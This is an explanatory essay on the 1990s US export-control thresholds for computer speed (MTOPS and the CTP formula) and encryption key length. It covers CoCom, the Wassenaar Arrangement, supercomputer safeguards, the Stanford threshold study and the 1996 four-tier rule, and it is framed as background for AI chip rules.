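# US export limits on computer speed and encryption key length in the 1990s, and what they imply for AI compute rules

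## What an export-control threshold is meant to do

An export-control threshold is a number in a government's trade rules above which a product needs official permission to leave the country. Products that rate below it usually don't need permission. During the 1990s the United States set thresholds for computers, based on calculating speed, and for encryption products, based on the length of the secret key. Ordinary commercial products came to exceed both. The government raised the computer limits repeatedly and later moved them to a new measure of speed. It dropped most of the key-length limits in January 2000. Parts of both regimes survive, and since 2022 US rules on AI chips have again relied on performance numbers.

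### Dual-use goods and licences

Nearly all the goods at issue are "dual-use". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that issues the rules, applies the term to items with civil uses as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction uses. Fast computers are the standard example. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for the US Congress, lists weather forecasting and climate modelling among their applications, alongside simulated nuclear tests and battlefield command. Licensing is a compromise between a ban, which would end a large legitimate trade, and free sale, which would allow the military uses along with the civil ones.

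An export licence is permission for a particular sale. The exporter tells the government what the item is, who will receive it and how they will use it, and officials decide whether to allow the sale. This takes time and often involves more than one department. A 2000 Washington Monthly article by Erik Wemple, which argues for looser controls, describes the Defense Department reviewing an application to sell computers to a chocolate factory in Brazil. The department wanted the company's assurance that nobody would divert the machines to nuclear weapons work before it would consent.

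Many exports skip this procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* explains that a licence exception lets a seller ship goods that would otherwise need a licence, if the sale meets stated conditions. The seller certifies that the sale qualifies and needs no prior written approval. Before 1996 the American rules made the same distinction between a "validated licence", which covered an individual application, and a "general licence", which was a standing permission for any sale that met its terms.

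Crossing a threshold usually meant that an exporter needed individual permission instead of relying on standing permission, and seldom meant a ban. The threshold depended on the buyer's country. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's rule of February 1994, *Computers* (1994), several limits applied at once, all measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exports to Iran and Syria needed a licence for any computer rated at 6 MTOPS or more. Most other destinations could receive machines of up to 260 MTOPS under a general licence, and approved countries could receive machines of up to 500 or 1,000. A computer rated at 1,500 or more was classed as a "supercomputer" and was subject to extra safeguards.

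### Who writes the rules

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use goods, listed on its Commerce Control List. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover the munitions list, which consists of weapons and other goods the government classes with them. Which list a product was on could matter more than any numerical threshold. Encryption devices fell under the State Department's rules in the early 1990s, although commercial demand for them was growing quickly. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a panel of computer specialists complained that these restrictions were holding American firms back against foreign producers of network products.

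A national limit achieves little if the buyer can get a comparable product elsewhere, a condition the rules call foreign availability. Countries therefore coordinate their controls through international bodies. The United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It kept a common list of controlled goods, and members could block one another's exports, but the arrangement was loose. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom rested on no treaty, and that of its 17 members only the United States controlled re-exports, the onward sale of goods already exported.

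CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in September 1996 with 33 founding countries and was designed to be weaker. Members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods by consensus, and each applies the lists through its own laws. As McLoughlin and Fergusson explain, no member can overturn another's decision to sell, and a member may supply what another has just refused. The members also include Russia and India, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, although the United States kept special limits on computer exports to both countries in the late 1990s.

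### Denial, delay and the appeal of a number

An export control can aim to deny a country a product altogether, or only to make that country wait, pay more or settle for something worse. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, observed that policy had emphasised denial. It added that the United States also gains when adversaries can acquire technology only at greater cost, effort, delay and uncertainty.

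Denial and delay call for different evidence. One smuggled machine may defeat a policy of denial but barely weaken a policy of delay, because a leaky control can still hinder its target a good deal. This distinction helps make sense of the conflicting accounts of CoCom. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which countries of concern secretly acquired and used Western high-performance computers during the Cold War. Galeev and Sastry are much less impressed by the enforcement, and list smuggled mainframes and supercomputers. Yet they too judge that CoCom broadly worked, and note that Soviet ministries and agencies bid against one another for the same machines and distributed them badly.

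According to Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, export controls in general assume that governments know whom to direct them against, can control the transfer, and can define the item. A numerical threshold supplies that definition. In 1994, states negotiating CoCom's replacement adopted criteria that the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints among its best-practice documents. The criteria include whether governments can specify an item clearly and objectively, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether it is available outside the member countries. A speed rating or key length does well on the first criterion because the maker can work it out from the design before anything ships, an official can check the working, and two honest people should get the same answer.

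A speed limit also doesn't rely on what the buyer says, as a rule about use does. The National Academies panel gave the example of a weather research facility that also runs military programs on its supercomputer, which the panel called "diversion-in-place". Because the machine never moves, an inspector who finds it where it belongs learns very little. With a speed limit, officials don't have to guess at the buyer's intentions for machines below the limit. They still have to guess for faster machines, because judging a licence application involves asking who the buyer is and what the machine is for.

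Even an objective specification depends on an honest description of the goods. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union obtained restricted computer-controlled machine tools from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, and its submarines became quieter. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Norwegian trade ministry had listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese ministry had registered them as older models that CoCom did not restrict.

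A deeper difficulty is that computer speed was a proxy for what worried Washington, which was warheads, codebreaking and stealthy aircraft, and it was a better proxy for some of these dangers than for others. William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, thought it a poor one. He told the Washington Monthly that computers "aren't a chokepoint" and that a government that wants to stop nuclear proliferation should control enriched uranium and centrifuges. He had a good case for a first bomb, since, as McLoughlin and Fergusson note, engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. But they add that more sophisticated weapons do require advanced computers, and that a country with data from real tests can use such computers to test less and so hide its progress.

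### What the two numbers measure

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. US export rules in the 1990s rated computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The CTP formula started with the time each processor needed for an operation, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for all the processors into one figure.

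A computer's theoretical speed is the speed it would reach if its circuits never stood idle. For example, a circuit that takes a hundredth of a microsecond to add two numbers has a theoretical speed of 100 million additions a second. Real programs run more slowly, by an amount that varies with the program, because the circuit often has to wait for data from memory or for a result from another processor. Regulators preferred the theoretical figure because it gives each machine a single rating, which anyone can calculate on paper. However, two machines with the same rating may perform very differently on a real program.

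An encryption key is a string of bits, ones and zeros, that controls how a program scrambles a message. The key has to stay secret even if the scrambling method is public. An eavesdropper without the key can still try every possible one, and each added bit doubles the number to try. Key length therefore limits how hard a message can be to read by trying keys, though a badly designed product may have weaknesses that make a long key irrelevant. Officials can establish key length from a product's design, as they can a computer's peak speed.

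Supercomputers and software differ in controllability, the degree to which governments and sellers can keep track of where a product goes at a tolerable cost. The National Academies panel described the supercomputer of 1991 as heavy, made in small quantities, and dependent on its maker for service over many years. A foreign agent with a single copy of a program, by contrast, could easily smuggle it out or send it over a telephone line. A threshold can therefore be equally precise for both goods and still be much less useful for software.

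### Three ways a threshold goes stale

An export-control threshold can fail in three ways. Ordinary products can come to exceed it, the metric can stop measuring what matters, or people can come to need less of what is measured to get the same result. It is useful to distinguish these failures because their remedies differ.

The clearest case of ordinary products passing a limit is the licence level of 12.5 MTOPS, which the Clinton administration inherited in January 1993 and which reflected the technology of 1990. By September 1993, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), that level matched a 33-megahertz Intel 486 processor, in a machine that "a serious amateur" might buy for home use for about $1,000. Anything faster needed a licence. Two years earlier, the National Academies panel had still placed high-end personal computers with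 the 486 chip in a "middle ground" of products too new, specialised or expensive to sell in great numbers, some of them with important military applications. The panel thought commodities were impossible to control. It defined a commodity as a product that met six of eight tests, including cumulative production of a million units, a price below $25,000 and no special qualifications to buy, and gave a personal computer built on the older 286 chip as an example.

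By the summer of 1993, new Pentium and Alpha computers were nearly ready. The Washington Monthly article puts their speed at 200 MTOPS, 16 times the limit. An industry lobbyist warned that tens of thousands of advanced computers would ship before the end of the year, and that the Commerce Department would receive more export license applications than it could handle.

It is hard to say how much trade was at stake. The Washington Monthly reported that a little over a third of the $30 billion in annual overseas computer sales needed licences in 1992. HPC Select News reported that the 1993 reform would free $24 billion at once and perhaps $6 billion more later. Those two sums also total $30 billion, so they appear to cover all overseas computer sales rather than just the licensed part.

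In September 1993 the administration lifted the licence requirement for machines of up to 194 MTOPS and proposed a limit of 500 MTOPS to CoCom, 40 times the old level. Raising the limit was a sensible fix for this particular problem, because the market had moved while the rating itself remained sound and no weapons designer had found a way to manage with less computing power. Critics still saw a loss, and one called the decision an open invitation to proliferators everywhere. They had a point to the extent that a higher limit also releases computers for any military uses that need speeds between the old limit and the new one.

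Raising a threshold does not help if the metric no longer measures what matters. Goodman and colleagues found that the speed rating missed key requirements of many military applications. Command and intelligence systems, for instance, depend on how well computers communicate with one another, which a measure of processing power does not capture. Clustering, the linking of many separate computers to work on one task, created a related problem. When a limit applies to each machine as it is sold, a buyer can still combine permitted machines into a much faster system. These problems require a different measure, or a rule about something other than the machine.

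The last kind of staleness is harder to see, because the product and its rating may both stay the same while a better method or better data lets the user reach the same result with less computing. Evidence for this in the 1990s is thinner. Goodman and colleagues reported that many of the most important American military applications were moving toward computers too common to control. They conjectured that most national security applications already ran on such computers or would by the end of the decade. But they had not had time for a comprehensive review, and the shift they describe reflects both users making do with modest machines and those machines getting faster.

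If a military use comes to require less computing power, a regulator who wants to keep it out of reach has to lower the threshold. But as ordinary products become more powerful, the regulator has to raise the threshold to avoid restricting them. When both happen together, the range of workable thresholds shrinks, until no threshold can exempt home computers and still stop weapons designers.

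## Defining a supercomputer by its speed, 1984–1994

American firms were once almost the only makers of very fast computers, so the US government could limit the spread of these machines on its own. Japanese manufacturers became serious competitors in the early 1980s, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to regulate supercomputer exports jointly. According to Goodman and colleagues, the two governments spent the next seven years coordinating sales of the ten or so fastest computers, which they identified by model.

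A speed threshold already lay behind the list, and new models came under the same controls once they exceeded 100 Mflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. (A floating-point number consists of digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation, which suits the very large and very small quantities in scientific work.) But the Commerce Department published none of this. Officials told the few American manufacturers informally which machines counted as supercomputers and what precautions a particular sale required. The manufacturers came to think these decisions were arbitrary and suspected that their Japanese rivals faced a looser standard.

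In the mid-1980s India tried to buy a supercomputer from Cray Research of Minnesota to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a year of deadlock before negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. India had asked for the XMP-24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 Washington approved a $20 million sale of the XMP-14, which had one, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister then told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of India's parliament, that the two models contained exactly the same technology and identical processors. He was defending the purchase and had reason to play down the difference. Still, if he was right, Washington was limiting the amount of computing power India could buy, not the type of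 technology, and a number can express such a limit more clearly than a pair of model names. Publishing that number would also let manufacturers work out whether the limit covered their next machine.

### From 160 Mflops to 195 MTOPS

The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 required the Commerce Department to define a supercomputer. In December of that year, the department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops and a standard formula for measuring speed. The threshold was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a machine designed in the 1970s.

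The industry thought this was too low. In January 1990 the department proposed new rules with three levels, which it promised to review every year. *U.S. Supercomputer Makers Challenge Export Proposal* (Markoff, 1990) reports that exporters would need a licence for any machine above 100 Mflops. Special safeguards would begin at 150 Mflops for most countries and at 300 Mflops for 23 American allies, while the Warsaw Pact countries would remain under embargo. The department presented the plan as a relaxation, but IBM objected that a 100-Mflops definition would classify most of its large commercial computers as supercomputers. Industry executives warned that the rules would cover some desktop machines by the end of the year.

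The American Electronics Association, a trade body, proposed a threshold that would adjust automatically. Officials would average the peak speeds of the two most powerful computers on the world market. A sale to a Western industrial country would need a security plan only if the machine exceeded 25 per cent of that average. For other countries, and for those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the threshold would be 10 per cent. Markoff wrote that the average could well be in the thousands of Mflops. If it were 4,000, the two limits would be 1,000 and 400 Mflops, far above the government's 300 and 150.

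A moving threshold would have avoided a new argument each time ordinary computers got faster. But it would also have separated the limit from the weapons work that justified it. If the fastest machines doubled in speed, the limit would double too, whether or not warhead designers needed more speed. The government kept fixed numbers and periodic reviews. Goodman and colleagues found that officials tended to postpone the reviews until industry had applied considerable pressure.

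Meanwhile, in June 1990, CoCom, the Western allies' export-control body, adopted a new measure of computer speed called composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). One MTOPS is roughly one Mflops, but CTP also covers arithmetic on whole numbers and can rate everything from home computers to the largest Crays on a single scale.

The United States and Japan adopted the new scale when they renegotiated their arrangement in 1991. They dropped the list of names and defined a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS. Each government could take 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The White House (1991) said the purpose was to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, and that the two countries would consult before every supercomputer export to a country of concern. President Bush later told Congress that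 the controls also mattered for codebreaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. One number now had to cover all these uses, although nobody had shown that they became dangerous at the same speed.

### How to calculate a rating

The CTP formula appears in a technical note to the export regulations. The Bureau of Export Administration revised it in February 1994, and the *Commerce Control List* (2001) in the Export Administration Regulations gives the same method. The formula applies to each "computing element", typically the circuit that does arithmetic inside a processor. The calculation has three steps.

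The exporter begins with each element's rate, R, in millions of operations per second. If one operation takes t microseconds, then for floating-point arithmetic

R = 1 / t

using addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For whole-number arithmetic, R is normally 1 / (3t), where t is the time for an addition, so these simpler operations count for a third as much.

The next step adjusts for word length, WL, which is the number of bits in the numbers the element works on. This gives the element's theoretical performance, TP:

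TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The bracket equals 1 for 64-bit numbers, two-thirds for 32-bit numbers and one-half for 16-bit numbers. An element that handles shorter numbers gets a lower rating, but the penalty is mild, since halving the length from 64 bits to 32 cuts the rating by a third.

A machine with one element has a CTP equal to its TP. If there are several, the exporter ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds them up with a discount on all but the first:

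CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

When the elements share a memory, every coefficient C is normally 0.75. When they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, the coefficient is 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, 0.60 for elements 33 to 64, 0.45 for elements 65 to 256, and 0.30 after that. If such an element's channels carry less than 20 megabytes a second, the exporter also multiplies its coefficient by the actual rate divided by 20, except for fast elements among the first 12.

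A hypothetical 64-bit processor from about 1994 illustrates the formula. It runs at 150 megahertz, or 150 million clock cycles a second, and completes one floating-point addition or one multiplication in each cycle. The example assumes that nothing else on the chip calculates at the same time. The speed is plausible for the period, since *High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, puts mass-produced microprocessors at 50 to 200 million instructions a second. One operation takes 1/150 of a microsecond, so R is 150. The word-length adjustment for 64 bits is 1, so the processor rates 150 MTOPS, below the 1991 definition of a supercomputer.

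A workstation with four of these processors and a shared memory would be rated at 150 + (3 × 0.75 × 150), or 487.5 MTOPS. That is two and a half times the 1991 threshold and about a third of the 1,500 MTOPS threshold that replaced it in 1994.

The result depends heavily on details of the chip. If the same processor can do an addition and a multiplication in one cycle, the exporter must treat it as two elements under the note. The chip's rating is then 150 + (0.75 × 150), or 262.5 MTOPS. This makes a desktop machine with one such processor a supercomputer under the 1991 definition.

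| Invented machine | CTP (MTOPS) | At the 195 threshold | At the 1,500 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor, one operation per cycle | 150 | Below | Below |
| One processor, addition and multiplication together | 262.5 | Supercomputer | Below |
| Four processors, one operation per cycle | 487.5 | Supercomputer | Below |
| Four processors, addition and multiplication together | 937.5 | Supercomputer | Below |

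A shared-memory machine built with the simpler chip reaches exactly 1,500 MTOPS with 13 processors. With separate memories and fast channels, 64 of these processors rate about 6,500 MTOPS, although their individual ratings add up to 9,600.

### What the rating leaves out

Memory has little effect on the calculation. The exporter times an operation on numbers already in the processor's registers, the small stores next to its arithmetic circuits, and counts the time needed to fetch numbers from main memory only if the machine has no such operations. The amount of memory doesn't affect the rating, even though a simulation too big for the machine's memory may run at a small fraction of the rated speed.

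The formula accounts for connections between processors only crudely. A channel that carries 200 megabytes a second adds no more to the rating than one that carries 20, and the formula ignores the delay before a message arrives. The note also forbids exporters to add together the ratings of machines linked by a local area network, or by any connection that works through software. In the example above, four workstations on an office network therefore rate 150 MTOPS each, while the same four processors in one box rate 487.5. This was a reasonable judgement when networks were slow and few programs could use them. But IBM was already advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Advertising is weak evidence of how well the cluster did the Cray's work, but it shows that a manufacturer saw a market for such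 clusters.

The CTP rating's largest omission was probably software. Goodman, Levin and colleagues examined the iPSC/860, a parallel computer from Intel that used the company's ordinary commercial microprocessors. They thought its hardware "all but useless" without Intel's proprietary system software, on which the company had spent hundreds of person-years. A foreign laboratory could fairly easily buy the chips, which the CTP rating measured, but would still find the software very hard to reproduce.

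The technical note doesn't explain why it leaves software out, but there are good reasons to. A buyer can replace software after delivery. A rating based on test programs could be out of date once somebody wrote a better compiler, the program that translates a programmer's instructions into the machine's own. Somebody would also have to choose the test programs, and a manufacturer might then tune its machine to do badly on them. A theoretical peak needs no test programs, and better software can bring a machine closer to it but never past it. That made it the cautious choice for an official worried about what a buyer might eventually do. Another rule in the note is similarly cautious. If a manufacturer's own brochure claims that two parts of a computer work simultaneously, the exporter must assume that they do.

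The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the formula with adjusted peak performance.

### What the buyer had to accept

The 195 MTOPS threshold mattered because supercomputers came with security safeguards, conditions meant to prevent or expose any use that the licence did not allow. These could include round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could enter the computer room, and software that recorded what the machine was doing for later checking.

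Rules published in 1992 set five levels of strictness by country. Trade between the United States and Japan, the two supplier countries, needed no safeguards. Major allies such as Britain and France faced minimal safeguards. Buyers in South Korea or Sweden needed a safeguards plan, and buyers in a further group of countries also needed a certificate from their own government. For the most restricted countries, such as Iran, every safeguard formally applied, but officials would generally refuse the licence anyway. Since most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan, the heavier conditions affected a minority of sales.

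In a later version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's standard plan, the buyer certifies that it will use the computer only for activities the bureau has approved. Some of the record-keeping took little time; the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) estimated five minutes for each usage log and half an hour for a monthly report. Guards and supervising staff were a greater burden. India's Cray, which went to the national weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, remained under direct US security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*.

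Some evidence suggests that the safeguards worked there. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), an account of the sale of another Cray, describes how Indian aeronautical engineers tried to use the weather service's machine for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft. The staff turned them away, and the Indian press complained of American high-handedness. Cray officials cited the episode as proof that their safeguards were effective, but they had a commercial interest in saying so. The case shows only that the safeguards could stop outsiders who asked openly. Diversion-in-place, in which an authorized user misuses the machine, is much harder to detect.

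That problem was more serious in Israel. In 1989 American officials refused Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion, a technical university, because the university did research on nuclear-capable missiles. A later sale to an Israeli university network went ahead under a security plan that promised Cray's staff access to the computer. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, from the Wisconsin Project, a research group on nuclear arms control, objected that the network would be open to Hebrew University, which a study had identified as a source of physicists for Israel's nuclear laboratory at Soreq.

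US government departments also disagreed about whether to rely on safeguards at all. In December 1992 Cray wanted to sell a $2 million machine to China's weather service. The Los Angeles Times' *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (1992) reported that the State and Commerce departments supported the sale, while the Defense Department resisted it because it feared military uses.

### Workstation makers become supercomputer firms

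These conditions made sense for a machine that cost $20 million and sold in small numbers. The manufacturer already sent its own engineers to keep such a computer running, and a guard cost little compared with the machine. The burden was heavier for a $2 million machine. It was absurd for workstations, which were powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers, because there were too many to post a guard beside each one. Goodman, Levin and colleagues put worldwide sales at about 500,000 workstations a year, in a $15 billion market that also included servers and add-on boards, so the average workstation can't have cost much more than $30,000.

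By the early 1990s the fastest workstations were passing the 195 MTOPS limit. Their manufacturers had welcomed the 1991 agreement, or at least the more open process that came with it, but the government was now beginning to treat them as supercomputer companies. In early 1993 President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, whose computers film-makers used to create the special effects in *Jurassic Park*. An employee challenged him to raise the limit because the firm's workstations exceeded it.

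The company's chairman, Ed McCracken, raised the industry's needs again over lunch with Clinton that September. According to HPC Select News, the president then sent his aides a note telling them to be bolder. The administration proposed to redefine a supercomputer as a machine of 2,000 MTOPS or more, about ten times the old figure and the number the lobbyists had requested. The old figure plainly no longer separated supercomputers from office equipment, and the new one was not necessarily wrong. But it was hard to present as a finding about weapons when it matched the industry's request so exactly. Goodman and colleagues later complained that much of the debate over the controls had lacked good data or a clear method.

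The United States could not make this change alone, because its arrangement with Japan set the definition. Negotiators met in October 1993 and by December had agreed on 1,500 MTOPS instead of the 2,000 the United States wanted. The Bureau of Export Administration put the new level into effect on 24 February 1994 and announced in the same rule that the United States was still seeking 2,000. All four hypothetical machines in the table above would have fallen below the new threshold, including a workstation with four of the more capable processors.

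The rule also affected computers already abroad. Once a machine qualified for export under a general licence, the conditions on its original licence lapsed for both the seller and the foreign owner, though limits on re-export remained. Raising the threshold could therefore remove safeguards from existing installations as well as new sales. The bureau tried to stop buyers from assembling a supercomputer in stages. An exporter could not use GFW, one of the main general licences, to ship equipment that it knew would bring a computer up to 1,500 MTOPS. But this restriction applied only if the exporter knew, and customers had no reason to disclose plans to add processors later.

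## Microprocessors, the Stanford test and the 1996 rule

Buyers could add processors later because supercomputers and workstations had come to use the same parts. Traditional supercomputers used processors that their manufacturers designed specially for speed. Microprocessors, which fit a whole processor on one mass-produced chip, used to be much slower. But by 1995, Goodman and colleagues found, a workstation with one processor could match or beat a single-processor Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s. Clock speeds had risen from about 40 megahertz to between 150 and 300. The new chips could also carry out more than one instruction per clock cycle, and spent less time waiting for data because they kept some of it in small, fast memories called caches.

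The cost of special processors then became hard to justify. A microprocessor took billions of dollars to develop and manufacture, and only the personal computer and workstation markets were big enough to recover that. So Cray built its T3D, a large parallel machine, from Digital Equipment's Alpha chips, and IBM used its workstation processors in its SP2.

Workstation makers were meanwhile putting several processors with a shared memory into one box, an arrangement called symmetric multiprocessing. Silicon Graphics was the first of them to do so, in 1988. Sun followed in 1992, and by 1995 they all had such models. Digital's held up to 12 processors, the Silicon Graphics Challenge up to 36, and a Cray model, the CS6400, up to 64. The performance of these machines rose about a hundredfold in three years. Many customers were companies that wanted a cheaper replacement for a mainframe, so the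 market no longer depended on scientists or weapons laboratories.

Under the CTP formula, adding processors could take one of these machines from far below the 1994 supercomputer threshold of 1,500 MTOPS to nearly three times that figure. With two of the hypothetical 150-MTOPS processors used earlier, a shared-memory machine rates 262.5 MTOPS. With 36, it rates 150 + (35 × 0.75 × 150), or about 4,090 MTOPS.

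### Why manufacturers lost track

Owners of most of these machines could upgrade them without help by switching them off, inserting new processor boards and restarting. Owners of a CS6400 could do it without switching it off. This mattered to export control because manufacturers had relied on their service engineers as "eyes and ears" at customers' sites. If no engineer had to visit, the manufacturer might never learn that a customer had turned a small computer into a large one.

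Low entry prices made the problem worse. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a PowerChallenge with two processors and $1.2 million for one with 18. Many universities and corporate departments could approve purchases under about $500,000 themselves, so the small version had a wide market, and every buyer got a chassis with room for more processors. Manufacturers also sold through dealers. Digital sold directly only to large corporate accounts and left other customers to resellers and firms that built its computers into their own systems. When a dealer bought in bulk, the manufacturer might not know where each machine went. The machines were small enough to move easily and needed no special room or liquid cooling. Two or three years after a model appeared, it usually had a busy second-hand market.

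Computers could still be traced, and Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. They accepted that officials, sellers and users would disagree about how much burden was tolerable. Companies' estimates of how many installations they could track before it became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Cray and Silicon Graphics were still confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they couldn't know how many processors each one contained. As a working rule, Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when enough units were in use for a second-hand market to form.

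### Three premises

In early 1995 the US government was preparing for new talks with Japan on the supercomputer definition, and a working group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a study. Goodman and colleagues wrote theirs as a contribution to it. They argued that controls on high-performance computers (HPCs), the term then replacing "supercomputers", rest on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require these machines. Without them, users cannot solve the problems, or can solve them only in a severely degraded form.
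2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to pursue the same or similar uses.
3. The machines have features that make effective control possible.

If either of the first two premises is false, the control has no purpose. A country that cannot manufacture an advanced fighter, for instance, gains little from a computer that can design one. If only the third is false, the control might still be desirable, but it won't work. None of the premises is specific to the computers of 1995, so one can also ask whether they hold for AI chips.

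The authors left the second premise largely to foreign-policy and intelligence officials. They turned the other two into numbers. Let U be the rating of the most powerful uncontrollable machine from the established supplier countries, and F the rating of the most powerful machine that countries of concern can build or obtain elsewhere. The lower bound for a sensible threshold is whichever is greater:

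L = max(U, F)

A threshold below L restricts computers that a determined buyer can get anyway. Each military use has a lowest rating, m, at which it is practical. The upper bound, H, is the smallest m above L. A threshold higher than H would allow the sale of computers suited to a use that the government could still have hindered.

A government may pick any number between L and H. Choosing one near L means controlling whatever can be controlled, even if nobody has identified a danger at that speed. A number just below H protects the same known uses and restricts less trade. Goodman and colleagues also considered going above H if sales were large and few uses were lost, but they did not try to weigh trade against security themselves.

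### India's Param and the lower bound

To estimate F, the Stanford study looked at computers built in Russia, China and India. India's work drew the most attention because it was partly a response to the controls. Safeguards kept most Indian scientists from using the Cray in New Delhi, and foreign supercomputers were expensive as well as restricted. In the late 1980s Indian institutes therefore began serious work on parallel computers, using chips they could buy on the open market.

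The best known result was the Param 8600 of 1992, which India built without a strong chip industry of its own. It combined Intel's i860 processors with transputers, chips with built-in links for passing data to their neighbours. With 64 processors, it had a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second. By 1995 more than 30 Param systems were in use, in India and in countries including Canada, Germany and Russia, and the centre responsible for the series employed over a hundred software developers.

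The controls gave India a reason to learn how to build parallel computers, with some delay and inconvenience, but it still depended on American technology. The Param relied on imported chips. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, gives an estimate of about 2,000 MTOPS for the series, from US Energy Department officials who had been unable to get access to test the machines.

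The Param did not set the lower bound either, because the most powerful computer that a restricted country could readily obtain was probably a Western one. Builders in India, Russia and China could once make up for slow processors by combining many of them, but Western workstation makers were now doing the same with faster chips and much larger sales. Foreign builders also got detailed chip specifications later than the manufacturers' favoured customers, and still had to write the software to make many processors work together. Goodman and colleagues expected them to stay months or years behind.

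The Stanford study put U, the speed up to which computers could not be controlled, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, based on machines such as the Challenge and the CS6400 in their largest configurations. It projected about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. The near forecast was fairly safe because, under the two-year rule, the machines that would become uncontrollable in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995. The forecast for the end of the decade depended on computers that had not been built. The estimates gave little weight to clusters of workstations, which did well only on some kinds of problem.

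### What military users needed

To set the upper bound, the Stanford researchers asked people who ran the programs to name the least powerful computer that could still do this work. The question was unusual because engineers are used to asking for more computing power. The researchers then looked up the CTP rating of each machine named.

In weather forecasting, for example, the computer speed needed can depend on the quality of forecast required. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast with points 120 kilometres apart. Forecasts for military operations needed points 45 kilometres apart, which required a computer of more than 10,000 MTOPS. A threshold between the two figures would not stop a country from forecasting the weather, but it might stop it from forecasting well enough to plan an air attack.

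For other uses, speed mattered surprisingly little. During the Gulf War, most of the American military communications network ran on workstations rated at 20.8 and 53.3 MTOPS. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but worked efficiently by the ground attack of February 1991, entirely because of better software on the same computers.

Above the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues found two groups of uses. The first started at about 7,000 MTOPS and included acoustic sensor development, radar image processing, and a shipboard infrared system for finding targets. The second started at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather prediction, unmanned aircraft, and the simulation of nuclear explosions by a country with test data. Since the lower bound (L) was 4,200 and the first group (H) started at 7,000, a threshold could still be set between them.

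But most of the uses that had justified the controls in 1991 no longer fell within the range. The authors judged that a first-generation nuclear weapon and most codebreaking needed no more computing power than uncontrollable machines could provide, and that neither was still a legitimate basis for the controls. Apart from more advanced warheads, the case for a threshold now rested largely on sensors, weather and battlefield systems, and they were unsure that these were as compelling as the Cold War reasons.

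The bounds also did not last long. Once L rises past 7,000 MTOPS, the first group of uses can no longer be controlled, and H moves up to the second group, at 10,000. If L passes 16,000, most of the second group is lost too. The regime can continue after the two bounds meet, because there may be a more demanding use higher up. The authors thought, for example, that a planned array of underwater microphones would need at least 120,000 MTOPS. The first premise fails only when L has passed every use that matters. The third fails if L comes close to the speed of the fastest computers on the market, because almost nothing is then left to control. In June 1995 L was not yet close to that level, since at least 250 computers on a list of the world's 500 most powerful installations were above it.

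This makes the test more useful for moving a threshold than for deciding when to abandon one. Each time L reaches H, officials can look for another use and set a higher threshold. Goodman and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking for a list of critical uses. Officials would remove any use that people could carry out at comparable cost on uncontrollable machines.

### The four tiers

In January 1996 the Clinton administration replaced the 1,500 MTOPS threshold with a rule that divided the world into four groups of countries. Officials assigned countries to a tier on six criteria: weapons programmes of concern, membership of non-proliferation and export-control agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. The limits, as GAO summarised them, were these:

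| Group | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
| Tier 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, Brazil and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| Tier 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers; above 7,000 for everyone |
| Tier 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | For almost any computer, with refusal expected |

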